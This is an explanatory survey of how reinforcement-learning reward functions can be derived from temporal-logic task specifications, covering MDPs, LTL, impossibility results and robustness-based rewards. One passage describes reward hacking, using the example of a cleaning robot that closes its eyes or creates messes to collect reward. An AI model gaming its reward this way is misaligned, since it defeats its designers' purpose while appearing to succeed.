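# Reward functions built from formal and grounded task specifications in reinforcement learning

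## Tasks, rewards and temporal logic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that earn the most reward overall. A person usually writes the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function, by hand. This is hard because an agent can find ways to collect the reward that have little to do with what the designer wanted. In 2016 and 2017 several research groups tried to automate this step. A designer would state the task in either plain English or temporal logic (a formal language for statements about how events follow one another), and a program would derive the reward function from the statement.

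### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting state (or a probability distribution over starting states) and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that the agent moves to state s′ when it takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The agent normally knows S and A but not T, and must learn T by acting and observing the results.

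Suppose a robot has to fetch a box from the far end of a storeroom, and part of the floor is wet. A state records which tile the robot is on and whether it is holding the box. The actions are moving to a neighbouring tile and closing the gripper. The wheels can slip, so a move occasionally ends one tile to the side.

A policy π is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, a probability for each action. A Markov reward function r(s, a) gives a number for the current state and action, without regard to earlier events. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later, so that a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum:

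J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

In the storeroom example, suppose that γ is 0.9, that the wheels grip perfectly for now, and that the robot gets a reward of 1 when it picks up the box. The direct route takes 10 steps and is worth 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. It crosses one wet tile, at step 5. A dry route takes 14 steps and is worth about 0.23, so the robot takes the direct route. The designer therefore adds a penalty w for standing on a wet tile. The direct route is now worth 0.35 − 0.59w, so the robot prefers the dry route once w exceeds roughly 0.2.

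The figure of 0.2 comes from the map and the discount factor, not from the instruction "fetch the box and keep off the wet floor". Making w very large doesn't solve the problem either. If we let the robot slip again, the dry route might carry a half-percent chance of one skid onto a wet tile around step 5. With w = 100, that risk lowers the expected discounted return by about 0.3, which is more than fetching the box adds, so the robot does best by never setting off.

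### The two jobs of a reward

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar warehouse robot in their tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. The robot's designer has to choose when to give rewards, how large to make them compared with the penalties for collisions, and how finely to grade progress. In their view, this work conflates task specification (what the agent should accomplish) with reward shaping (what feedback will help it learn).

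A reward that describes the goal well can be hard to learn from. Rewarding the storeroom robot only when it grips the box is close to a plain statement of the goal, but a beginner that moves at random may need very many attempts before it reaches the box, and until then every policy earns zero reward. So the designer adds a small reward for each step towards the box. This reward is meant to help learning, but it counts towards the same total as the reward for gripping the box. If stepping back carries no penalty, the robot may earn more by moving back and forth than by picking the box up. Some ways of shaping a reward provably leave the best policy unchanged, but improvised shaping has no such guarantee.

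Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 experts a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, thirst returns at random, and the aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry, and 0 otherwise, captures the task exactly.

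Even so, 53% of the experts wrote reward functions whose best policy departed from the task. They tended to grade each situation separately, whereas the algorithm adds the grades up over time. For example, if the reward for being "hungry but not thirsty" is at least as high as the rewards for being fed, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink. The percentage comes from 30 people and one toy environment, so it may not generalize. But a correct reward function existed in the format the experts were using, so the failures come from using one set of numbers for both purposes, not from a limit on what reward functions can represent.

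### Labels and operators

The alternative is to write the task down separately, as a specification that defines which sequences of events count as doing the task. Temporal logic formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false in each state. The storeroom needs three: *box* (the robot is holding the box), *wet* (it is on a wet tile) and *door* (it is at the door). A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions that are true there. In a simulated grid L is a lookup table, while on a real robot it may be a classifier applied to camera images. L turns the robot's sequence of states into a sequence of label sets, such as {door}, {}, {wet}, {}, {box}. Whether a formula holds depends only on that sequence.

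Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, takes the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (⇒) and adds four operators for time. For any formulas φ and ψ, at a given step:

- ○φ ("next") holds if φ holds at the following step.
- ◇φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- □φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later step.
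- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

"Until" is the strong version: if ψ never comes true, φ U ψ is false, however faithfully φ has held.

Nesting the operators yields quite elaborate instructions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), describes an office robot that must keep visiting two offices forever, stay out of the conference room whenever it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. With O₁ and O₂ for the offices, C for the conference room and B for the break room, the task is □◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B. The order of the operators matters, because □◇O₁ means that the robot will always visit the first office again, while ◇□O₁ means that it eventually stays there forever.

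Most textbook reinforcement learning tasks need far less. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, matched five common types to short formulas, which look like this in the storeroom:

| Task type | Formula | Meaning in the storeroom | Textbook counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | ◇box | Get hold of the box at some point | Driving a car up to a hilltop |
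| Avoid | □¬wet | Never touch the wet floor | Keeping a pole balanced on a cart |
| Sequence | ◇(box ∧ ◇door) | Get the box, and be at the door then or later | A taxi collecting and delivering a passenger |
| Stabilise | ◇□door | Reach the door at some point and stay there | Swinging a pendulum upright and holding it |
| Reach while avoiding | ¬wet U box | Touch no wet tile before getting the box | Crossing a grid to a goal square past a bad one |

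Writing the formula requires choices that the English leaves open. The robot might have to avoid the wet floor only until it reaches the box, written ¬wet U box, or at all times, written ◇box ∧ □¬wet. Jothimurugan and colleagues use the second pattern for their warehouse, and it also rules out wet tiles on the way back. The sequence formula allows the robot to visit the door before the box, provided that it visits the door again after reaching the box.

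### Satisfaction probability

Slipping wheels mean that one policy can produce many different runs, some of which satisfy the formula and some of which do not. The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that it produces a sequence of states that makes the formula true:

J_φ(π) = Pr(a run under π satisfies φ)

Learning from a specification means looking for the policy that maximises the probability of satisfying it in an MDP whose transition probabilities the agent does not know. For ¬wet U box, suppose a short route runs along the edge of the puddle for four tiles, with a 5% chance of skidding in at each. The probability of satisfying the specification on this route is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. A longer route that stays away from the puddle has a probability of 1, so it is preferred whether it takes 14 steps or 1,400, and the designer has no penalty to tune.

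That indifference to time is a departure from discounting, and it is not always desirable. In an example from the tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues, one action reaches the goal immediately with probability one half and otherwise never reaches it. Another leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the goal with some small probability at each step. Choosing the second action satisfies the specification with probability 1, however small that chance is and however long the wait.

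This objective is hard to use with an ordinary learning algorithm for two reasons. First, a formula is true or false of a whole run, so it specifies the task but doesn't guide the learner towards completing it. Second, whether a run satisfies the formula may depend on history in a way that no Markov reward function can capture. For example, suppose a robot must walk to a shelf and come back, carrying nothing, and its state is the tile it stands on. Halfway down the aisle, a step towards the door is right if the robot has already been to the shelf and wrong if it has not, but the state is the same in both cases.

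### Rewarding histories, 1996 to 2014

Planning researchers had long before encountered the problem of rewards that depend on history. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) observed that people often want to reward behaviour that stretches over time, and that it is difficult to build a state space by hand with just enough memory to do this. They instead attached rewards to temporal-logic formulas about the history, and gave an algorithm that automatically constructs an equivalent MDP whose enlarged states carry the necessary memory. Standard methods can then solve this MDP. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) describe a typical case, a reward for meeting a request within k steps. These methods were developed for planning, though, where the solver starts with a model of the process.

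Two papers from 2014 dropped that assumption. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, April 2014) made the probability of satisfying the specification its objective. The agent builds a model of the MDP from observed transitions and treats a state as known once it has visited it often enough. It repeatedly plans on the known part so that, within a fixed T steps, it is likely either to make progress on the task or to reach something it has not yet learned about. With high probability, the final policy's chance of success within T steps is close to the best achievable. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with T.

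The other paper, *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014), is closer to later work because it produces a reward function. The Berkeley group translated an LTL formula into an automaton, a finite machine that changes its internal state as it reads the labels. A successful run keeps returning to some of these states and must eventually stop visiting others. The group ran the automaton alongside the MDP, gave a positive reward in the first kind of state and a negative one in the second, and used an ordinary learning algorithm to find a policy.

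They proved that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, the algorithm will find such a policy, given a discount factor close enough to 1 and a large enough penalty. The values needed depend on the MDP, so numbers again had to be set by hand. Where no policy satisfies the formula with probability one, they had only simulations, including one of a traffic network, to suggest that the results were reasonable.

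### What changed in 2016

Up to this point, the motive was mostly control engineering. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, put badly specified objectives near the centre of a list of practical accident risks. Its recurring example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no messes, or make messes to clean if it is rewarded for each one it cleans up. Amodei and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning a solution that maximises the formal objective but defeats its purpose.

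Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues described two broad kinds of useful work in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a second agenda of the same year from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One makes it easier to specify intended goals as objective functions. The other aims at systems that stay safe when the objective is somewhat wrong. The agenda gave a reason for this line of work but no method, since temporal logic is not among its eight topics.

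*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) retells the story of the mess-making robot in its introduction as a reason to generate rewards from formulas. If the task is ◇□clean, meaning that the office must at some point become clean and stay clean, a run either satisfies the formula or fails to, so the robot gains nothing from extra rounds of spilling and mopping. Temporal logic does not help with the robot that closes its eyes, however, if *clean* is true whenever the camera shows no mess.

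In December 2016, Li and colleagues at Boston University and MIT published work that used the robustness degree as the reward. This is a number for how strongly a run satisfies or violates a formula. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, who worked at MIT, Boston University and three other universities, had used the same measure that September in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They motivated their work with a drone whose dynamics were uncertain, and did not mention the safety agenda. In April 2017, Littman and colleagues, including Fu and Topcu, followed with geometric LTL, a variant whose operators expire at random. Over the same two years, other groups trained systems to turn spoken or written commands in plain English into reward functions.

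## Why one reward function does not fit every environment

Littman and colleagues (2017) wanted task specifications to be environment-independent, meaning that the same specification leads to the right behaviour wherever the agent has to act. They argued that rewards are an excellent way to control an agent but a poor way to state a task so that it carries over from one environment to another. They concluded that the designer should write an intermediate specification, which a program then turns into rewards for each environment.

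Few would dispute the premise about control. A learning algorithm needs only a number at each step, and decades of research have gone into algorithms that use it well. Rewards also describe tasks well when all the outcomes share a unit, such as time, money or energy. It is harder to assign a reward to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork, two of the paper's examples.

The storeroom robot illustrates the other premise. It took the dry route once the penalty for a wet tile exceeded roughly 0.2. That threshold depended on the dry route taking 14 steps and the direct one 10. If someone moves the shelves so that the dry route takes 30 steps, the penalty has to exceed about 0.52. The instruction is still "fetch the box and keep off the wet floor", but with a penalty of 0.3 the robot now walks through the puddle. Littman and colleagues compare the reward function to a program that takes the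 environment as input and outputs a policy, and the same program ought to work on every input.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function over states and actions has no meaning in an environment with different states and actions. A temporal logic formula can be reused there because it mentions only propositions such as *wet* and *box*. Somebody still has to supply a correct labelling function for each new storeroom, so some of the environment-specific work moves from the reward function to the labelling function.

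Littman and colleagues constructed a small example in which rewards written over labels fail. A designer might, for example, give 1 for reaching the goal and −r for each step in any state labelled "bad". This would be just as portable, and many people would try it first.

### The slip example

The task is to reach a goal g without touching a bad state. From the starting state the agent has two actions:

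- Action a₁ leads to a bad state b₁ for one step, and then to the goal.
- Action a₂ leads to a harmless state and then to the goal with probability 1 − p. With probability p the agent slips into another bad state, b₂, and stays there forever.

Action a₁ never accomplishes the task, while a₂ accomplishes it with probability 1 − p. So a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1. The expected discounted returns are

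V(a₁) = γ² − γr

V(a₂) = (1 − p)γ² − p(γ + γ² + γ³ + …)r = (1 − p)γ² − pγr / (1 − γ)

Setting V(a₂) > V(a₁) and rearranging gives

r(1 − γ − p) > pγ(1 − γ)

As long as p is below 1 − γ, the agent prefers a₂ when

r > pγ(1 − γ) / (1 − γ − p)

With γ = 0.8, the penalty has to exceed 0.16 when p = 0.1, 0.48 when p = 0.15, and 3.04 when p = 0.19. Once p reaches 1 − γ, here 0.2, no penalty works because the left-hand side of the inequality is zero or negative for every positive r. At p = 0.3, the inequality holds only if r is below −0.48, which means rewarding the agent for entering bad states.

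A larger penalty can't help because the agent receives it on every visit to a bad state. Action a₁ brings one visit, which counts for γ = 0.8 after discounting. Action a₂ brings a 30% chance of endless visits, which count for 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Raising r therefore lowers the value of a₂ more than that of a₁. The task is to avoid ever touching a bad state, but the reward depends on how often the agent does so. Raising γ makes the problem worse. At γ = 0.99, no penalty works once the slip probability reaches 1%.

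A reward function can create the right incentives in this case if it penalizes the two bad states differently. Littman and colleagues conclude that no reward function can, but they gave both states the same penalty. If the penalty is 1 for b₁ and 0 for b₂, then with γ = 0.8, a₁ is worth −0.16 and a₂ is worth 0.64(1 − p), so the agent chooses a₂ whatever the slip probability. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any fixed policy that picks one action in each state, some Markov reward function makes that policy optimal. The simplest such function rewards the agent for taking the action the policy prescribes.

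These rewards work only because the designer who set the penalty for b₂ to zero already knew that b₂ was the trap and b₁ the shortcut. If the two states swapped places, the same reward would lead the agent through b₂. The slip example therefore shows that a reward that penalizes all bad states equally can fail whatever the size of the penalty, and that fixing it requires knowing the environment's layout.

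The formula ¬bad U g has no such trouble, since it assigns a₁ a satisfaction probability of 0 and a₂ one of 1 − p. (Littman and colleagues write at one point that their version of this formula, in which the operator can expire, selects a₁. By their own definitions it selects a₂.)

### A theorem about unknown environments

The slip example concerns one kind of reward, but Alur and colleagues asked whether any translation from formulas to discounted rewards could preserve optimality. The translation can use the states, the actions, the starting state, the labels and the formula, but not the transition probabilities. It must produce a reward function and a discount factor below 1. It preserves optimality if, whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the formula.

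They proved that no such translation exists even for ◇goal, one of the simplest formulas. Their proof uses a choice between a direct action and a waiting state, like the one in the example from Jothimurugan and colleagues. Let q be the probability that the direct action reaches the goal rather than a dead end, and ε the probability per step of moving from the waiting state to the goal.

1. Suppose that some reward and discount factor work for all values of q and ε. Take q = 1 and ε = 0. The direct action always succeeds and waiting never does, so the direct action must have the higher return, by some margin.
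2. Now lower q slightly below 1 and raise ε slightly above 0. Waiting now succeeds with probability 1, because the agent leaves the waiting state sooner or later, and the direct action succeeds a little less often than that. Waiting has become the better policy.
3. If ε is small enough, the agent will almost certainly still be waiting when discounting has made all further rewards negligible. The return from waiting has therefore barely changed. Neither has the return from the direct action, so the margin survives and the reward still favours the wrong policy.

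Jothimurugan and colleagues set q = ½ and give a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal. At a discount factor of 0.9, the direct action is worth

γ / (2(1 − γ)) = 4.5

Waiting is worth

εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε))

which for ε = 0.01 is about 0.74. So the policy that succeeds half the time scores six times as high as the policy that always succeeds.

The designer could fix the reward in this example by raising the discount factor. Comparing the two expressions shows that waiting wins when ε > (1 − γ)/γ, so for ε = 0.01 any γ above about 0.9901 works. But a γ just above 0.9901 fails if ε is 0.001. The theorem generalizes this result. Every reward fails in some environment, even though each environment on its own may have a reward that works. Alur and colleagues review several constructions that are correct for any LTL formula once a discount factor or similar parameter is close enough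 to 1, but how close it must be depends on the transition probabilities. The 2014 method of Sadigh and colleagues had the same limitation.

One can also read the theorem as evidence that the formula misstates the task. A designer who writes ◇goal probably doesn't mean that a robot may wait 10,000 steps to avoid a small risk of failure, and a discounted reward that favors acting sooner despite the risk might be closer to the intention. This is a reason to make the specification language account for how long a task takes, as Littman and colleagues do with operators that expire, but it doesn't make ordinary LTL any more suitable for translation into discounted rewards.

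### What Markov rewards can express

The results so far are about environments the designer does not know. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, gave the designer full knowledge of the environment and asked which tasks a Markov reward function can express there. (Littman is one of the authors of this paper too.) They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. Alice's task can take three forms:

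- **A set of acceptable policies.** The reward must make all of these policies optimal and every other policy worse.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice might call some policies great, some good and some terrible, and leave the rest unranked. The expected returns must respect her ordering.
- **An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length.** This can convey a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

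For each form, they found tasks that no Markov reward function captures. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, A and B, on every trip, and should turn left at exactly one of them. The acceptable policies are left at A and right at B, or right at A and left at B. If a Markov reward function makes both policies optimal, then left and right are both optimal at each junction, so turning left twice is also optimal, although Alice wanted to rule it out.

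Abel and colleagues also gave algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, produce one. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm computes how often each policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected return is a sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these frequencies, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality. The algorithm requires the acceptable policies to tie with one another and to beat every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. A linear program then either finds rewards that meet these conditions or shows that there are none. The algorithm runs in polynomial time. In the extended abstract of *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues suggest that a negative answer can reveal that the state leaves out something the task depends on.

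One experiment tested how common it is for a task to have no suitable reward function by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The failures are clearly not confined to specially constructed puzzles, but the exact shares are a poor guide to practice because random sets of policies are not the tasks people ask robots to do.

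Their result about several environments bears most directly on Littman's second premise. Given a finite list of environments with the same states and actions, the algorithm can look for one reward function that expresses the task in all of them. Sometimes each environment has a suitable reward function, but no single one works for all of them. This can happen even without temporal logic or infinite waiting. As Abel and colleagues put it, Alice has to know precisely which environment Bob will inhabit.

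Skalse and Abate set a stricter standard, under which a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, from best to worst. They reason that a learner in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward also has to be right about the mediocre ones. They then examined three classes of task.

Tasks in the first class combine several objectives. A single Markov reward can express such a task only if the task amounts to a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards. This excludes maximising the worst of the scores, maximising speed provided that safety stays above a threshold, and strict priorities, such as comparing policies on dryness and using speed only to break ties. In one finite storeroom, a heavy enough weight on dryness will still pick out the best policy under that priority, but no weight ranks all the other policies correctly. How much these ranking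 errors matter depends on how far from optimal the learner is likely to end up.

Risk-averse tasks raise the same problem. A designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such preferences by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate proved that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no new Markov reward can incorporate this function, because if two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant.

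They call the remaining class modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The agent doesn't have to return, but it must not enter a state from which it can't. In any particular environment, an ordinary reward can express this, for instance by penalising every such state. But the designer has to list those states, and the list changes with the transition function. Apart from trivial cases, no single reward expresses a modal task in all environments.

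### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true.

One formal account defines a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The goal is defined independently of the environment, which only determines which histories a policy can bring about. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the distribution of histories it produces is always at least as good.

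Four of the conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. Any two options must be comparable, and the preferences must not form a cycle. Mixing both options with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change which is better. If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be as good as B. Given these axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be the resulting change in utility, but that reward may depend on everything that happened before.

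A fifth axiom makes the reward Markov. It states that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on t alone. Bowling and colleagues proved that all five axioms hold exactly when there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where u is the utility of a history.

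The task of walking to a shelf and coming back to the door shows how the fifth axiom can fail. For a robot that hasn't been to the shelf, going to the door is worth no more than standing still. If the robot visits the shelf first, going to the door completes the task, while standing still does not. The difference in value is now positive, but multiplying the original difference of zero by any factor γ(t) still gives zero. The task with the two junctions breaks the same axiom.

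The slip task, however, satisfies all five. Let r be 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and let γ(t) be 0 on reaching either the goal or a bad state and 1 elsewhere. The expected total is then the probability of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, which is 0 for a₁ and 1 − p for a₂. This amounts to ending the episode at the goal or the first bad state, with no discounting before then. A Markov reward can therefore express Littman's task in every environment if the designer may also choose where discounting applies. The conflict in the slip example came from combining a constant discount and a repeated penalty with a task in which only the first bad state matters.

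### How much memory repairs

A common reply to examples like these is that the designer chose the wrong state, and that an ordinary reward would be enough if the state also recorded what had already happened. Littman and colleagues make this point about their own example, where a single bit is enough to record whether the agent has entered a bad state.

The effect of the bit depends on how the designer uses it. If the agent receives the penalty only on its first visit to a bad state, a₂ is the better action when r > pγ/(1 − p). A suitable penalty now exists for every p below 1, but it still depends on p. At γ = 0.8, it must exceed about 0.34 for p = 0.3 and 7.2 for p = 0.9. If the bit instead cancels the reward for reaching the goal, a₁ has value 0 and a₂ has value (1 − p)γ², so one reward function works for every slip probability.

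Memory also solves the shelf task and the junction task, in which the right action depends on something the robot did earlier. It helps with some forms of risk aversion too. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If the designer penalises variance heavily enough, the agent does best by choosing the opposite of what it first received, which it can do only if the state includes that first reward.

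Discounting is a separate problem. Suppose the robot has perfect memory and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the box without having touched a wet tile. It can take a 10-step route with a 0.81 chance of staying dry or a 14-step route that is always dry. At γ = 0.9, the risky route is worth about 0.28 and the safe one about 0.23, so the robot chooses the risky route. The proof by Alur and colleagues covers the general case, where the reward can depend on the entire history.

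A deadline removes the difficulty. If the first H steps determine whether the formula is true, the designer can give a reward of 1 at step H when it is true and 0 otherwise. Every successful run then receives its reward at the same step, so discounting reduces all the rewards equally and policies are ranked by their probability of satisfying the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues give this as a general translation for tasks with a fixed horizon. The translation requires memory, and the agent gets no feedback until the end.

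Without a deadline, the designer can replace discounting with the long-run average reward per step. Alur and colleagues showed that reaching a goal and avoiding a hazard then translate correctly into reward machines, which are finite automata that give rewards based on what has happened so far. They also proved that no reward machine that reads only the labels works in every environment for "visit b infinitely often", and left open whether one tailored to the states and actions could. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) supplied such a translation for all LTL formulas. It also proved that a correct translation to average rewards is impossible in general without memory, that is, when rewards depend only on the current transition, even if the transition probabilities are known.

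Some goals can't be expressed as a reward function, however much the agent remembers. Suppose a designer wants the fastest policy whose chance of a skid is at most 5%. A slow, safe policy is then preferred to a fast one with a 10% chance. Now mix each of them half and half with a policy that never skids. The mixture containing the fast policy has a 5% chance of a skid, so it is allowed, and it is preferred if it is faster than the other mixture. Mixing has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom. Remembering the current run can't fix this, because whether a skid is acceptable depends on how likely skids are across all possible runs.

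Memory does not help with modal tasks either, because a record of the past does not show which states the agent could still return to. LTL is no better than rewards for these tasks. Skalse and Abate point out that an LTL formula describes only what happens along a run, so it cannot require the robot to keep open a return path that it never uses. Branching-time logics can express many such requirements because they can refer to the different futures available from a state.

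## Rewards that measure how well a formula is satisfied

The robustness degree is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it, and its size shows by how much. A storeroom robot that stops a hand's width from the box and one that never leaves the door both fail ◇box ("eventually reach the box"), but the first robot's score is closer to zero. Aksaray and colleagues took the measure from 2009 and 2010 work on continuous signals and turned it into a training objective.

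### From distances to a score

The atomic propositions have to be inequalities, such as "the distance to the box is below 0.5 m". An inequality of this kind is called a predicate. The score of any formula then follows from a few rules:

- A predicate f(s) < c scores c − f(s), the distance to the threshold.
- ¬φ scores the negative of φ's score.
- φ ∧ ψ scores the lower of the two scores, and φ ∨ ψ the higher.
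- □φ scores the lowest value that φ takes at any step, and ◇φ the highest.
- For φ U ψ, take each step in turn and find the lower of ψ's score there and φ's worst score before it. The formula's score is the highest of these values.

"And" takes the minimum of its parts' scores because every part must hold. "Always" takes the minimum over time because its condition must hold at every step. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because they need only one part or one time step to succeed.

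Suppose the robot must get within 0.5 m of the box at some step, and must always stay more than 1 m from the centre of a round puddle. The formula is ◇(d_box < 0.5) ∧ □(d_wet > 1). Here is a short run, with distances in metres:

| Step | d_box | 0.5 − d_box | d_wet | d_wet − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.8 | −1.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

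The highest box score is 0.3 and the lowest puddle score is 0.2, so the run scores 0.2. It satisfies the formula and would still satisfy it if something pushed the robot by a little less than 0.2 m at every step. The run would have scored −1.3 if it had ended at step 1 and −0.4 if it had ended at step 2. Both shorter runs would fail the formula, but a learner can use their scores to rank them.

### Signal temporal logic and Q-learning

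Aksaray and colleagues used signal temporal logic, which builds formulas from predicates and attaches a time interval to every temporal operator. In their example, a patrol must visit regions A and B every 3 minutes during a 10-minute mission, which is written □[0,7](◇[0,3]A ∧ ◇[0,3]B). Starting from any moment between minute 0 and minute 7, the patrol must visit each region within the next 3 minutes.

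They wanted to use Q-learning for two objectives, the satisfaction probability and the expected robustness. This standard algorithm keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair, which estimates the total discounted reward after taking that action in that state. After each step, it moves the entry for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the highest entry for the next state.

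Neither objective fits tabular Q-learning. Q-learning maximises a sum of rewards received at each step, whereas robustness is a maximum or minimum over a whole run. The Q-table also bases each action on the current state alone, but on a patrol the right move depends on which region the robot visited last.

To deal with the history, Aksaray and colleagues made each state a list of the last τ positions, with τ just long enough to evaluate the inner part of the formula. If the inner operators look 2 steps ahead, τ is 3, and a grid of 16 cells then has 676 possible histories. To obtain a sum, they used the log-sum-exp approximation of a maximum:

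max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ (1/β) log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))

The largest term dominates when β is large, and the error is at most log(n)/β. They then dropped the logarithm and the factor 1/β, leaving a sum with one term per step. If the formula begins with "eventually", the reward at each step is e^(βρ), where ρ is the robustness of the inner formula over the latest τ positions. If it begins with "always", the reward is −e^(−βρ). For the satisfaction probability, they replaced ρ with 1 if the inner formula holds and 0 if it doesn't.

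Their main theorem is that the best policy for the approximate objective scores within log(n)/β of the optimum on the true one, where n is the number of scored steps. A large β makes this gap small but also makes the rewards enormous, which slows learning.

However, the proof has a gap, because it assumes that the policy with the highest expected sum also has the highest expected logarithm of the sum. This is true if every policy has only one possible outcome, but it can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose a robot has to visit a region at least once in a ten-step run. One action puts it there for the last nine steps with probability one half, and otherwise never. A second action always takes it through the region for a single step. With β = 50, each step in the region earns e⁵⁰ and any other step earns 1, so the first action's expected return is about 4.5 times the second's. Choosing the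 first action lowers the satisfaction probability by 0.5, while the theorem allows a loss of at most 0.05. As in the slip example, the return counts every visit when only the first one matters.

The simulations still gave good results. The robot moved in the intended direction on a grid 93% of the time. In one task, it had to reach a corner region within 7 steps. Policies for both objectives succeeded in nearly all of 1,000 test runs, but average robustness was 1.50 for the policy that learned from robustness and 0.52 for the other. The robustness-trained policy continued to the deepest cell of the region, while the other tended to stop just inside.

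The other task was to patrol two neighbouring cells, visiting each at least once in every window of 2 steps. After 2,000 training episodes, the policy that learned from robustness satisfied the formula in 93.6% of 500 test runs. The policy that learned from satisfaction probability did so in only 73.2%, even though its objective was to maximise that probability. Aksaray and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit, because robustness distinguishes a near miss from an attempt that falls far short, whereas a learner that receives only a success or failure signal searches more or less at random until it first succeeds.

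This is good evidence that robustness can speed up learning, but the grid also made the two objectives similar. The robot is always at the centre of a unit cell, so every successful patrol has a robustness of exactly 0.5, and no policy can offset its failures with higher robustness on its successes.

With m cells and a history of τ steps, there can be up to m^τ states, which soon becomes a practical problem. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) replaces the history with one counter for each timed part of the formula. For "visit A within h steps", the counter jumps to its maximum when the robot is in A and drops by a fixed amount at each step outside A. With τ = 5, training took 18 minutes, compared with 290 for the older method. With τ = 6, it took 24 minutes, while the older method ran out of memory. The counters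 record whether a condition held but not by what margin, so this version maximises the probability of satisfaction rather than robustness. The paper's proof also repeats the faulty step with the logarithm.

### Truncated LTL and the toaster

Li and colleagues objected to the compulsory time limits of signal temporal logic. To teach a robot to put a beer in the fridge, for example, a designer would have to specify how long it may take to open the door, place the bottle and close the door. A limit that is too tight for the robot's motors makes a feasible task impossible. Their alternative, truncated linear temporal logic, evaluates formulas on finite runs of any length and needs no time limits. It also adds a "then" operator, where φ T ψ holds if ψ holds at some step and φ held at least once before it.

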